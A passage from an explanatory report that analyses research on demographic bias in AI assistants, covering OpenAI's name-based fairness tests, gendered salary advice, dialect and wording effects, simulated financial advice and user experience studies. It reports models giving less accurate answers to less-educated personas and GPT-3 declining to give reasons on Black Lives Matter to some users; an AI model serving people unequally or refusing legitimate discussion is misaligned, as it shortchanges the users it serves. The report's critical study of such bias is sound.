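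The same rate is very low for one person. Someone who makes ten requests a week, all with a stored name, would get such an answer about once every two years. One nudge towards nursing or away from engineering probably changes few careers, though it could matter to someone choosing a degree.

ChatGPT has so many users that almost any fault will produce a large total, so the total alone can't show that ChatGPT makes society more biased. To show that, researchers would need to know what users would have read or heard without it. A school careers adviser who steered one pupil in a thousand towards a stereotype would be unusually fair. But a person can ask a second adviser with different habits, while many of ChatGPT's users rely on the same few models, which may all be biased in the same direction.

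OpenAI's own summary reports harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall and in less than 1% of the cases where the name changed the answer. The two percentages are easy to confuse, but the second is out of a smaller number of cases.

### OpenAI's tests of newer models

In 2024, OpenAI said that this method had become part of its standard evaluations and would inform decisions about releasing models. Its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, now include a shorter version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a conversation in which the user gives a typically male or female name, the model greets them by name, and the user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". GPT-4o is still used to judge the responses.

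The test uses more than 600 requests that produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary ones, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the difference in normal use.

| Model | Published score (lower is better) | Score before dividing by ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 | 0.0997 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 | 0.088 |
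| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 | 0.112 |

The scores show no clear trend. GPT-5.5's score is 27% higher than GPT-5.4's, but OpenAI says the difference is within the margin of error. OpenAI may have made progress after GPT-3.5 Turbo, but this test shows little further improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

As a proportion, GPT-5.5's published score is about 1.1%, more than ten times the rate that the 2024 study found for random requests. In the new test, the name appears twice just before the request, and the requests are ones on which an earlier model did badly, so the higher score doesn't mean ChatGPT has become ten times as biased. OpenAI's adjustment also assumes that these requests are exactly ten times as hard as normal. If the rate in ordinary use is still 0.1%, OpenAI should divide by more than 100 instead of 10. The score is therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often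 users see a stereotype.

Even the comparison may favour newer models, because OpenAI chose requests that exposed GPT-4o mini's weaknesses and a later model could have different ones. A fresh set of real requests for each model would find those weaknesses, but the results would be harder to compare over time. The test also covers only male and female names, so it leaves out race, where OpenAI's judge was least reliable.

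OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeats the test and charts the results without discussing them. Its opening list of the most important safety facts and the one in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both concentrate on cybersecurity and on whether safeguards work, and neither mentions bias towards users. These priorities may be reasonable, but they mean unequal treatment of users gets little attention even when OpenAI tests for it.

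### Advice about salaries

OpenAI's o3 model advised a male applicant to ask for a salary of $400,000 and a female applicant to ask for $280,000. The Next Web (2025) reports that the two requests were otherwise the same. The applicant was a fictional medical specialist in Denver, according to Women's Agenda's *AI chatbots often give gender biased salary advice*.

Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) gave models profiles of users that differed in sex, ethnicity or migrant status but had the same qualifications. FlowingData's *Salary negotiation bias from chatbots* (2025) lists five models in the experiments: GPT-4o mini, Claude, Llama, Qwen and Mixtral. The models suggested lower salaries for women than for men. The Next Web reports that the gaps were largest in law and medicine, followed by business administration and engineering, and almost disappeared in the social sciences.

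The models also suggested lower salaries for people of colour and Hispanic people. They tended to suggest higher salaries for expatriates and lower ones for refugees. A male Asian expatriate received the highest suggestions, above those for a native-born white man. Women's Agenda presents this result as part of the same pattern of bias, but combined profiles like this one are hard to interpret. "Expatriate" often implies a professional whom an employer has sent abroad on good pay, so the word may have raised the figure more than the applicant's ethnicity did.

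A single striking pair of answers is weak evidence, even when the study behind it is sound. Suppose a model has no bias, but its salary suggestions for the same person vary with a standard deviation of $40,000. About 3 in 100 pairs would then differ by $120,000 or more, and the woman would get the lower figure in about half of those. A researcher who ran a few hundred pairs could easily find such an example. The o3 example also doesn't come from any of the five models that FlowingData lists. Birchtree's *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs* similarly distinguishes the research from its coverage, and objects to the headline that ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries.

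### Why salary tests find larger differences

The profiles in the salary tests stated that the user was a woman, which a name only suggests. Names produced less bias than explicit statements in Staab and colleagues' audit, and something similar may happen with pay. Eloundou and colleagues cite work by Nghiem and colleagues (2024), in which changing a candidate's name altered recommended salaries by up to 5%. That is far less than the 30% gap in the o3 example, although the 5% is the largest difference between groups and the 30% comes from a single pair.

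Small differences are also easier to detect when the answers are numbers. If an assistant tells men to ask for $100,000 and women to ask for $97,000, an auditor can measure the gap precisely by averaging enough answers. OpenAI's judge saw one pair of answers at a time and had instructions to ignore minor differences. Such a judge might reasonably treat $97,000 and $100,000 as equivalent and miss a gap that recurs in every pair.

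OpenAI's overall rate also depends on what people ask, since it covers all requests, including those for computer code and translations, where sex is seldom relevant. If one request in a thousand concerned pay and every one of those answers were biased, they would add only 0.1 percentage points to the average. The study's separate figures for career advice are more informative, although that category covers much more than salaries. Those figures were also below 1% for all the models except possibly GPT-3.5 Turbo.

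Sorokovikova and colleagues found a similar contrast within their own study. The models they tested showed much more bias when estimating salaries than when answering questions about academic subjects, according to the passage FlowingData quotes. They argue that asking about pay is closer to a real conversation with an assistant, and that the risk grows as assistants remember more about their users. The first point is only partly right, because people who ask about pay seldom list their sex, ethnicity and migrant status in one message. The second is stronger, because an assistant with a memory may already have all three details stored.

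A lower suggested salary for women could also reflect real pay. Suppose men in a certain job earn $100,000 on average and women earn $90,000. A model that suggests those two figures reproduces the gap accurately, but it still gives the woman worse advice, because an employer has little reason to offer more than she asks for. If the employer would have paid $100,000, following the advice costs her $10,000 a year. If the model's suggestions for the same job differed by 30%, they would amplify the existing inequality. Researchers would have to compare the suggestions with pay data for each occupation to tell whether a model reproduces the pay gap or amplifies it.

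One defence of unequal advice is that employers may react badly to women who negotiate hard, so a lower request could be safer. That would justify telling a woman about the risk and letting her decide, but not quietly giving her a lower number when she can't know that a man would have received a higher one.

### Stated education and English

The correct answer to a factual question doesn't depend on who asks, so a wrong answer is harder to defend than a low salary suggestion. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, a 2024 study cited by Eloundou and colleagues, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attached a short biography of an invented user to multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 was less accurate when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English. The researchers also tested Claude 3 Opus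 and Llama 3, and used biographies of people from outside the United States.

An assistant may have good reason to explain things more simply to someone who left school early, but not to choose a different answer. A multiple-choice test doesn't require the model to explain anything, so the loss of accuracy can't be a side effect of simpler wording. This is a clear case of unequal service, and it affects people who may be less able to spot the mistake.

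This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that names made no difference to the quality of answers, because a name like Jennifer or Michael is weak evidence of a person's education, and the study didn't test education or fluency directly. It is also compatible with the weaker bias that Sorokovikova and colleagues found on academic questions, because their profiles varied sex, ethnicity and migrant status. The studies suggest that a user's sex affects advice more than factual answers, while signs of low education can affect factual answers too. But they used different models and questions, so confirming the pattern would take a single experiment that varies all these traits.

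Few people give an assistant their biography before asking a question, so persona prompts like these may exaggerate the effect. Memory could still supply the same information gradually, for example if a user mentions their job one week and their English lessons the next. Poole-Dayan and colleagues discuss how ChatGPT's memory might affect this bias. Developers have since replaced all three models tested in the study, so the size of the effect in current assistants is uncertain. OpenAI could measure it by repeating its names study with stored facts about education and language instead of names, and scoring the answers for accuracy.

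## Does the way people write change the quality of the answers they get?

Assistants can give different answers to people who want the same thing but word their requests differently. Amazon's shopping assistant usually failed to answer questions that left out the word "is", which is normal in African American English. When researchers simulated a lifetime of financial advice, women's requests led to about 4% less wealth than men's. Failing to understand a question is a fault, but the wealth gap is harder to judge because some people may have wanted safer investments.

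### Dialect

The best-known studies of dialect date from 2024 and tested models that OpenAI has since replaced. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo reply to informal letters, posts and text messages in ten varieties of English. Native speakers of each variety then rated the replies on five-point scales. Compared with replies to standard American and British English, replies to the other eight varieties scored 25% higher for demeaning content, 19% higher for stereotyping and 15% higher for condescension, and 9% lower for understanding the message. Replies to African American English, however, didn't seem more stereotyped than replies to the standard varieties.

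Each group rated replies to messages in its own variety, so both the raters and the messages differed between groups. Some of the gaps may therefore come from what the messages were about or from how different groups use a rating scale. Percentages can also make the differences sound larger than they are. A rise from 1.6 to 2.0 on a five-point scale is 25%, but both scores are near the bottom.

GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly answered in standard American English, whatever the user wrote. Telling it to copy the user's style raised its stereotyping scores by 9% and lowered its understanding scores by 6%. When GPT-4 copied the user's style, it scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo for understanding, but also 18% higher for stereotyping. One speaker of Singaporean English called an exaggerated imitation "slightly cringeworthy".

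Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied what models assume about the person who wrote a text. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes how they gave five models, including GPT-4, pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked which adjectives, jobs and criminal sentences suited the writers. The models linked African American English with negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and crime. However, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports that the models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes when the researchers mentioned race openly. The contrast was greatest in newer models trained with human feedback, which suggests that post-training had suppressed open prejudice without removing prejudice against the dialect.

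Harvey and colleagues object that the paired tweets differ in more than dialect. Crowdworkers wrote the standard versions, following instructions to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, and they often removed swear words too. In over 10% of pairs, the original contained more swearing than the standard version. Swearing can't explain the whole result, since most pairs had no such difference. But the standard versions were also more formal in general, which may explain part of the result.

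Later tests don't settle the matter. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, on 2,019 tweet pairs from the same collection, so the same objection applies. The bias was stronger when a model saw both versions together, which matters more for an employer comparing applicants than for someone chatting alone. Haq and Saldías found that two small open models refused requests less often when the wording imitated a dialect than when the user stated their identity, so dialect doesn't always lead to worse service.

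The clearest example of worse service is Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app, which gave more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to prompts in standard American English. Harvey and colleagues audited it with questions that Amazon had published as examples. They used a rule-based program to put the questions into five dialects, and also made versions in lower case, without punctuation and with typing errors. They entered all 720 prompts by hand.

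Rufus made far more errors when a question about a product left out the word "is". It got 6 of 108 answers wrong (6%) when questions took the form "Is this jacket machine washable?", but 25 of 36 (69%) when they took the form "This jacket machine washable?", because it searched for other products instead of answering. Judging by the counts, these 144 prompts all appear to be versions of six questions, so the exact rates could differ for other products, but a gap of 63 percentage points is unlikely to disappear altogether.

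The audit used a program to produce the dialects, so it shows how Rufus handled certain grammar, not how Black customers fared. Seshadri and colleagues partly filled this gap by testing a customer-service agent with real speakers, and that agent also served speakers of African American English worse.

### Wording associated with women

Smaller differences in wording can matter too. In *It's How You Ask*, a Johns Hopkins University study, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real WildChat requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. One style contained features that linguists have found more often in women's English: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", words such as "we" and "our", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other was direct, used "I" and "my", and avoided expressive adjectives.

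Van Koevering and Field gave both versions to GPT-4 and to older models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. Replies to the style associated with women were generally less formal and easier to read, with shorter words. The differences were clearest for emails and job applications. Asking the model to sign off with a man's or a woman's name had almost no effect, which fits OpenAI's finding that names seldom matter.

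It's less clear that the replies were worse. Plain language is often an advantage in an email, though an employer may expect a job application to sound more formal. Van Koevering said in an interview for *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) that an AI judge usually found the replies to the style associated with men more authoritative and competent. The judge may associate formality with competence, and the study didn't include the opinions of employers or colleagues.

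Some of the difference may also come from text the assistant adds around the requested document. In one of the paper's examples, a request that begins "Let's compose an email together" gets a friendly introduction before the draft, while the direct version gets only the email. If the scores covered the whole reply, such introductions would make replies to the first style look less formal even if the emails were identical.

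Van Koevering and Field argue that the models weren't just copying the style of the request. The better evidence for this comes from a separate analysis, which found that hedges and similar words carried over into the replies explained only part of the effect. The complexity of a request also explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of replies, and its formality explained at most 8% of the variation in their formality. These figures are weaker evidence because replies vary for many reasons, so copying could explain little of the total variation and still cause the whole gap between the two styles. For example, if replies to one style were on average one school grade harder to read, and replies within each style had a standard deviation of three grades, style would explain less than 3% of the variation even if copying caused the entire one-grade gap.

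The rewritten requests also combined features that are uncommon in real requests. In WildChat, about 5% of full-sentence requests contained hedges and fewer than 1% contained tag questions. The experiment therefore tested a strong form of this style, and most women's requests would probably produce a smaller effect.

### Earlier conversation and factual answers

Real conversations avoid this exaggeration, but they make it harder to tell which part changed the answer. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B by placing each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations before a fixed set of new questions about medical advice, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. They wrote the questions so that the right answer wouldn't depend on the user's identity.

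Both models' answers varied with the background of the user in the earlier conversation. For example, Llama 3 answered nearly half of the medical questions differently after conversations with Black users than with White users. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits, although the eligibility rules were the same. They also gave more conservative answers to political questions after conversations with older people, and were less likely to advise them to see a doctor.

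"Differently" here means a statistically significant change in the probability of answering "yes". With so many conversations, even a small change can be significant. The average effects for gender and ethnicity in the paper's chart reach about 0.1 in log odds, which would move a probability from 50% to 52.5%. The largest average difference in recommended salary was just over $400. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model's answers were least certain, so answers to ordinary questions would probably change less.

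The study's design can't show whether these changes come from the way people talk, as its title says, or from what they talk about. PRISM users from different groups chose different topics, and some may have stated their identity outright. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the results for Black users are weak evidence about Black Americans. The study does show that an earlier conversation can influence the answer to an unrelated factual question.

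### A lifetime of financial advice

Small differences in advice could add up if people followed it for decades. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to an assistant, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. After checks, the researchers kept the messages of 952 people.

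They then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 to at most 90. For each year, a program picked messages from someone of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures with the simulated person's own. For example, a message from a 25-year-old who earned about $75,000 and had $80,000 saved became one from a 26-year-old who earned $68,810 and had $24,380 saved. GPT-5.2 gave advice, and a smaller model turned it into amounts to spend, save and invest. The program then applied random changes in pay, employment and market returns before moving to the next year.

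Choukhmane and colleagues compared groups by repeating the simulation with messages from one group at a time. They kept the luck in jobs and markets the same, so any difference came from the messages and the replies to them.

| Whose messages the simulation used | Wealth at age 60 | Average share of wealth in stocks | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 (4.1%) less | 2.94 points lower | Almost the same |
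| People who missed at least one of five questions about finance, compared with those who missed none | $46,000 (4.1%) less | 1.64 points lower | More |
| People who hadn't used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 (5.7%) less | 0.43 points lower | 4.3% less |

The gaps have different causes. GPT-5.2 recommended fewer stocks in response to messages from women and from people who knew less about finance. It recommended saving less in response to messages from people who hadn't used AI for this purpose.

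No individual user could detect these gaps. When the researchers sent the same messages five times, the recommended share of stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, more than twice the gap between women and men. But a consistent gap adds up over many years and many users, whereas random differences tend to cancel out.

Overall, GPT-5.2's advice closely resembled that of Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, though the detailed comparisons between groups come from GPT-5.2. Choukhmane and colleagues also cite Foltyn and Olsson (2026), who tested 33 models on scenarios they wrote themselves. On average, those models recommended a stock share 1.8 points lower for women.

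### How much comes from the writing and how much from the label?

According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), women asking about money more often wrote "family", "grocery" and "pay", while men more often wrote "strategy", "crypto" and "growth". GPT-5.2 may have responded to these differences in wording, to the writer's sex, or to both.

To separate the two, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's sex and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman", so half of each sex's messages carried the wrong label. The table shows the estimated effect on the share of wealth that GPT-5.2 recommended holding in diversified stock funds, in percentage points for a single year.

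| | Labelled "I am a man" | Labelled "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a man | 0 (starting point) | −0.54 |
| Written by a woman | −0.96 | −1.50 |

Changing the writing but not the label (moving down a column) lowers the share by 0.96 points, and changing only the label (moving across a row) lowers it by 0.54 points. The writing therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gap of 1.50 points and the label for about one-third, though given the margins of error, the label's part could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half.

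Choukhmane and colleagues state that they separated two influences on a single year's advice and didn't divide up the 4.1% gap in lifetime wealth. MIT Sloan's press release nevertheless applies this split to the wealth gap. The simulations behind that gap had no added labels, so GPT-5.2 could learn a writer's sex only from what the person wrote. The label may therefore have contributed less than a third of the gap.

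The label had no measurable effect on advice about individual stocks, cryptocurrency and other risky holdings, where the whole gap came from the writing. Labels for race made almost no difference either. The recommended share of diversified stocks was 0.66 points higher for messages written by Black people than for messages written by White people, but adding "I am Black" instead of "I am White" changed it by only 0.03 points. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that developers may guard more strictly against unequal treatment by race than by gender. They also point out that such safeguards would catch a plain statement of race, but a model could still respond to a name or a dialect.

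### Is advice to take less risk worse advice?

Stocks have historically earned more than safer investments, so holding less in them led to less wealth on average. They also lose more in a crash. If stocks fell by 40%, a $100,000 portfolio with 65% in stocks would lose $26,000, and one with 62% would lose $24,800. Someone who needs the money soon, or who would panic and sell, might reasonably prefer the portfolio with less in stocks. When messages mentioned attitudes to risk, GPT-5.2 recommended about 2 percentage points less in stocks, which is sensible if those users were worried about losses.

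Wealth at 60 is also an incomplete measure of good advice, because people save in order to spend. Economists' standard models include a number for how much people value spending next year compared with spending now, normally a little below 1. GPT-5.2's advice implied 1.034, as if people cared more about the future than the present, so by that standard the savings it recommended were too high. People without experience of AI advice ended up with less wealth mainly because GPT-5.2's advice to them was to save less, so the advice they received may have been closer to the standard model. The study doesn't calculate which group would be better off overall.

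The effect of the label is harder to defend. The two messages contain the same finances, worries and goals, and differ only in the sentence "I am a woman". GPT-5.2's answer might reflect an assumption that women dislike risk more. Some research finds this on average, but an average is a poor guide to what one woman wants. As with the lower salary suggestions, she can't correct an assumption she doesn't know about.

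All of these gaps are small compared with how much the advice would change what people do now. A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and on average respondents held about 30% of their wealth in stocks. If they followed the advice every year, nearly everyone would own stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and the average share would be around 65%, declining after about age 45. Nearly everyone would also have more than $10,000 saved by age 30. The same broad pattern is also optimal in standard economic models. A woman who now has no stocks and little savings could therefore gain far more from following the advice than she would lose from the gap between women and men.

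Those gains depend on people following the assistant's advice every year. A single round of advice would raise the proportion of people who own stocks by only about 5 to 10 percentage points. If confident investors are also more likely to act on the advice, the real wealth gaps could be larger than the simulated ones.

### A choice, a lack of skill or a fault of design?

The part of the gap that comes from how people write could reflect their own preferences. A woman who asks about savings accounts may know that stocks usually earn more and still prefer not to own them. Giving her the same portfolio as a man who asks about growth would override a decision she is entitled to make. At most, the assistant should tell her roughly how much the safer choice is likely to cost her and let her decide.

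She may instead have mentioned savings accounts because she had never heard of an index fund. This is plausible because messages from people who knew less about finance led to lower wealth. If so, the remedy would be better financial education or help with writing prompts. "Regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is," Choukhmane told MIT Sloan.

Choukhmane and colleagues tested a prompt that such a professor might write. It gave the person's full financial details and assumptions about taxes and returns, and told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in lifetime planning. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 relied less on round numbers and recommended smaller spending cuts after a job loss. The implied value of future spending fell from 1.034 to a more realistic 0.990. But the model still seldom advised people to rebalance, which means selling some of what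 has risen in value to restore the planned mix of investments. Adding the missing financial details to people's own messages changed the advice much less, so most of the improvement came from the professional framing and instructions.

The study doesn't report whether the richer prompt narrowed the gaps between groups. Having everyone use the same template would remove differences in writing, but also the preferences people express in their own words. It wouldn't stop a model from reacting to statements such as "I am a woman".

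Asking users to write better prompts is a poor remedy when their questions are already clear. "This jacket machine washable?" is one such question, and Harvey and colleagues suggest training Rufus to handle that grammar. Van Koevering and Field likewise argue that it would be unfair to expect women to stop hedging. Software could rewrite their requests automatically, but the extra processing would in effect penalize their way of writing. Van Koevering and Field also tried adjusting how a small Llama model represents style internally, but its text stayed coherent only within a narrow range of settings. They recommend training models to write for the person who will read the document. The formality of a job application, for example, should suit the employer, however the applicant phrased the request. The models they tested already seemed to do this with politeness, which didn't depend on the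 style of the request.

For financial advice, an assistant could ask everyone a few questions before recommending anything, such as when they will need the money and what they would do if their savings fell by a fifth. This could also help distinguish the three explanations. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half of the women and men in a study a short explanation of stocks and savings accounts, have everyone answer the questions, and compare the advice they get. If women who had read the explanation asked for more stocks, a lack of knowledge was part of the cause. If they still preferred safer investments, the gap would look more like a choice. If women and men with the same finances and the same answers still got different advice, the assistant would be at fault.

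## What do people from different groups experience, and can they tell when an answer is biased?

When people discussed climate change and racial justice with GPT-3, their satisfaction depended on their opinions and education, but not measurably on their race or gender. In other studies, Black users reacted more strongly than White users to the same mistakes, and many people disliked an assistant that imitated their dialect. Users often miss bias, especially when it matches what they already believe or concerns a group they don't belong to.

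### How different groups rated GPT-3

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3’s communication with diverse social groups*, compared people's experiences of real chats. Between December 2021 and February 2022, they recruited 4,240 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. They excluded those who failed attention checks or never discussed the subject, which left 3,290 people and 26,211 exchanges.

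The researchers randomly assigned each person to discuss either climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement. Participants first answered questions about their background and their views on the topic. They then chatted with GPT-3 for 6 to 12 rounds and had to raise the topic themselves. Afterwards they rated the chat and answered the questions about their views again.

Chen and colleagues use "opinion minority" for the quarter of participants who least accepted human-caused climate change or least supported Black Lives Matter. This group rated the chat lower than other participants did. The table shows the differences in points on five-point scales, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and income and for the length and tone of participants' own messages.

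| Sceptics compared with other participants | Climate change | Black Lives Matter |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the chatbot | −0.32 | −0.30 |
| Satisfaction with the conversation | −0.42 | −0.54 |
| Intention to continue the chat | −0.61 | −0.91 |
| Willingness to recommend the chatbot | −0.69 | −0.94 |

Many ratings were near one end of the scale or the other, so these averages hide a lot of variation. An earlier version of the study, Chen, Shao and colleagues' *A critical appraisal of equity in conversational AI* (2022), compared the groups at several points in the range of ratings. On climate change, the gap in how much people felt they had learned was 1.02 points at the lower quartile and 0.48 at the upper one, so sceptics who disliked the chat seem to have disliked it intensely.

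People with less education also rated the climate chats lower, felt they had learned less and were less keen to continue. The paper describes this group once as people without a bachelor's degree and once as people with at most a high school education. The group made up 17.78% of the sample. The other 82.22% had at least a bachelor's degree, so the less educated group must include anyone who attended college without completing one. The share of graduates in the sample is about twice the share among American adults. People without a degree who do paid tasks online are probably more used to computers than most, so the gap could be wider among the general public.

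Women and men reported similar experiences, as did White and non-White participants. With about 350 non-White people discussing each topic, the study had a good chance of detecting a racial gap of roughly 0.17 standard deviations or more, so a large average difference is unlikely. But combining Black, Asian and Hispanic participants could hide a problem that affects only one of these groups. The study also used a version of GPT-3 older than ChatGPT, so the size of every gap may be different today.

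### Did GPT-3 change sceptics' minds?

The sceptics liked the chats least, but their views changed most. On climate change, they moved 0.20 points further on a 1-to-5 scale towards the scientific consensus than other participants. On Black Lives Matter, they moved 0.12 points further towards support. People without a degree moved 0.07 points further than graduates on climate change and no further on Black Lives Matter.

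These changes are small. The published paper describes the 0.20 points as nearly 6% more change, and the earlier version as nearly 4%. The simplest way to express it is as 5% of the four-point range between 1 and 5 on the scale. In the Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change*, Chen says the sceptics didn't suddenly embrace either cause.

Some of the extra change may have nothing to do with GPT-3. A very low survey score partly reflects a person's views and partly chance, such as misreading a question. The chance part tends to disappear when people answer again, so the lowest scorers usually move up a little and everyone else moves down (regression to the mean). Suppose attitudes have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and two surveys without a chat in between would correlate at 0.87. The lowest quarter would then gain about 0.20 points on the rest, enough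 to account for all of the extra change in attitudes to climate change. If people remembered their earlier answers and the correlation was 0.95, the gain would be about 0.08 points.

A comparison group that answered both surveys without chatting would have settled this, but the paper doesn't describe one. Regression to the mean can't explain the whole change, because Chen and colleagues report that the other participants also became more supportive. The share of participants' messages that expressed support also rose from 20% to 25% during the conversations. GPT-3 may have persuaded them, or they may have worked out which answers the researchers hoped for.

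The earlier version calls these changes "knowledge gain". That term fits a sceptic who comes to accept that people are warming the climate, but it fits changed views on Black Lives Matter much less well, because people can know the same facts about policing and still disagree about a political movement.

### Is it unfair to contradict a user?

An assistant could probably close the satisfaction gap by agreeing with everyone, but climate sceptics would then learn less, even if they enjoyed the conversation more. Equal satisfaction is therefore a poor goal when the user is wrong about a fact, and a gap in satisfaction isn't enough to show that an assistant serves groups unequally.

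The paper's abstract gives "climate deniers" and "racists" as examples of opinion minorities, but Chen and colleagues defined these groups by their rank within the sample. Someone can rank in the lowest quarter and still accept the science, so some of these people may only have been lukewarm. The researchers acknowledge that people with unpopular opinions may also hold power and resources. A wealthy executive who dislikes being corrected about the climate isn't in the same position as a tenant who gets poor legal advice because of how they write.

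The content of GPT-3's replies is better evidence about fairness. On climate change, GPT-3 was more likely to give links to outside sources to sceptics, and scientific reasons to people without a degree. These replies seem meant to explain, but GPT-3 couldn't look anything up, so its links might not lead to real sources. On Black Lives Matter, both groups got more replies that stated a preference without a reason. In one example, GPT-3 wrote that it would rather not talk about the subject because "this is a matter we truly disagree on".

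An assistant that refuses to give reasons serves the user poorly, whichever side is right. A person who opposes the movement can reasonably expect the assistant to set out the main arguments and evidence, as it would for a supporter. The problem is worse if the refusals go mostly to one side, because the assistant is then least likely to explain the other side's reasons to the people who most need to hear them.

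The tone of participants' messages may have caused some of these differences. GPT-3 continues a text in a similar style, and the researchers' exploratory analysis suggests that its replies generally reflected the emotional tone of people's messages. Someone who opens with an insult may therefore get a colder reply than someone who opens with a question, whatever their views. To separate the effects of tone and opinion, researchers could rewrite the sceptics' messages in neutral language, send both versions and compare the replies.

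People without a degree were less satisfied than graduates even after the analysis adjusted for participants' opinions, so the education gap is harder to excuse as a side effect of correcting people. GPT-3 gave people without a degree longer replies about climate change with fewer positive words, but the study can't show whether this caused their dissatisfaction. Across all participants, longer replies tended to get better ratings. Participants also complained about repetitive answers and about GPT-3 saying it wasn't human or couldn't understand them, though newer models may have fixed much of this.

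### The same mistakes can affect people differently

People may also experience identical service differently. Wenzel and colleagues (2023) recruited 54 Black and 54 White Americans who often used voice assistants such as Siri or Alexa, and asked them to try a new one over a video call. A researcher was actually choosing the replies and playing them in a computer-generated voice. Each participant made 14 requests, such as asking for the weather or a song. The assistant got one request wrong for half the participants and five wrong for the other half. Its errors included saying that it didn't understand and setting a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30.

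Black participants who encountered more errors felt more self-conscious than those who encountered fewer. They were also in a less positive mood and had lower self-esteem, both as individuals and as members of their group. They rated the assistant 4.46 on average, compared with 5.30 among Black participants who encountered one error, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. White participants rated the assistant slightly higher when it made more errors, but that difference could be due to chance. Their self-esteem fell, but by less than Black participants' did.

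The errors didn't depend on how anyone spoke, so differences in speech recognition can't explain the result. Wenzel and colleagues suggest that a misunderstanding reminds Black users of stereotypes about their intelligence or speech, while White users are more likely to blame the software. Their paper on the experiment, *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023), compares the errors to everyday slights between people. An audit that counted errors would have rated the service as equal for both groups, even though the errors affected them differently.

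With only 27 people in each combination of race and error rate, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it may have missed smaller reactions among White participants. It also measured feelings straight after one session. The higher error rate may be unrealistically high. Wenzel and colleagues based it on earlier research in which speech recognition got 35% of Black speakers' words wrong, compared with 19% of White speakers'. But an assistant can get one word in three wrong and still play the right song, so the share of failed requests could be much lower.

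Frequent failures may still have a cumulative effect on users. In *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), speakers of African American, Chicano, Native American and Gulf Coast English described frustration with speech recognition and a feeling of inadequacy. They had to keep monitoring how they spoke, an effort that error counts don't measure. They nevertheless had high expectations of the technology and were willing to help improve it.

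These studies concern voice assistants. A chat assistant that misunderstands typed dialect might have a similar effect, but people can reread and edit what they type, and they don't hear a voice misunderstand their speech. Testing this would require running the experiment with typed messages and errors chosen in advance.

### Assistants that imitate their users

One response to these problems would be to have assistants write in the user's own dialect. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested whether people want this. They recruited 498 Black Americans who used African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who used queer slang. Each person watched two short videos and answered hard questions about small details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. They got suggested answers in standard American English for one video and in their own dialect or slang for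 the other, and could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

Black participants accepted suggestions from the standard English assistant slightly more often, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. They also trusted that assistant more and found it more satisfying and less frustrating, with differences of about 0.2. Their stated preference for it was stronger, at 0.44. People's stated preferences were therefore an imperfect guide to which suggestions they accepted.

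Users of queer slang had no clear preference. When the assistant used slang, they felt more as if someone was there but also found it more frustrating. According to the paper's abstract, both groups relied more on the assistant when it used standard English, but for users of queer slang the difference was only 0.08 standard deviations and could be due to chance.

Participants' comments help explain the mixed results. One wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" Others felt mocked by the assistant, or thought that nobody uses slang in every sentence. A Black participant objected to an AI using the dialect if its programmer wasn't Black. Another thought the assistant didn't know how to speak proper English, which suggests that some people who use the dialect share the prejudice against it.

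GPT-4 wrote the suggestions in advance rather than in live conversation, and the researchers kept those that at least four out of five people recognised as the intended dialect or slang. The numerical results also cover only the roughly 400 people in each group who thought the assistant had used the dialect or slang successfully, which may have excluded some of the people who found the imitation least convincing. Many people also want short, plain answers during a quiz, and they might feel differently about slang in a chat about a bad date.

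An assistant can understand a dialect without imitating it, so the results don't weaken the case for assistants that understand dialect. If someone asks "This jacket machine washable?", the assistant can answer in standard English. It could imitate the dialect only for people who ask for that.

### Reading the same stories differently

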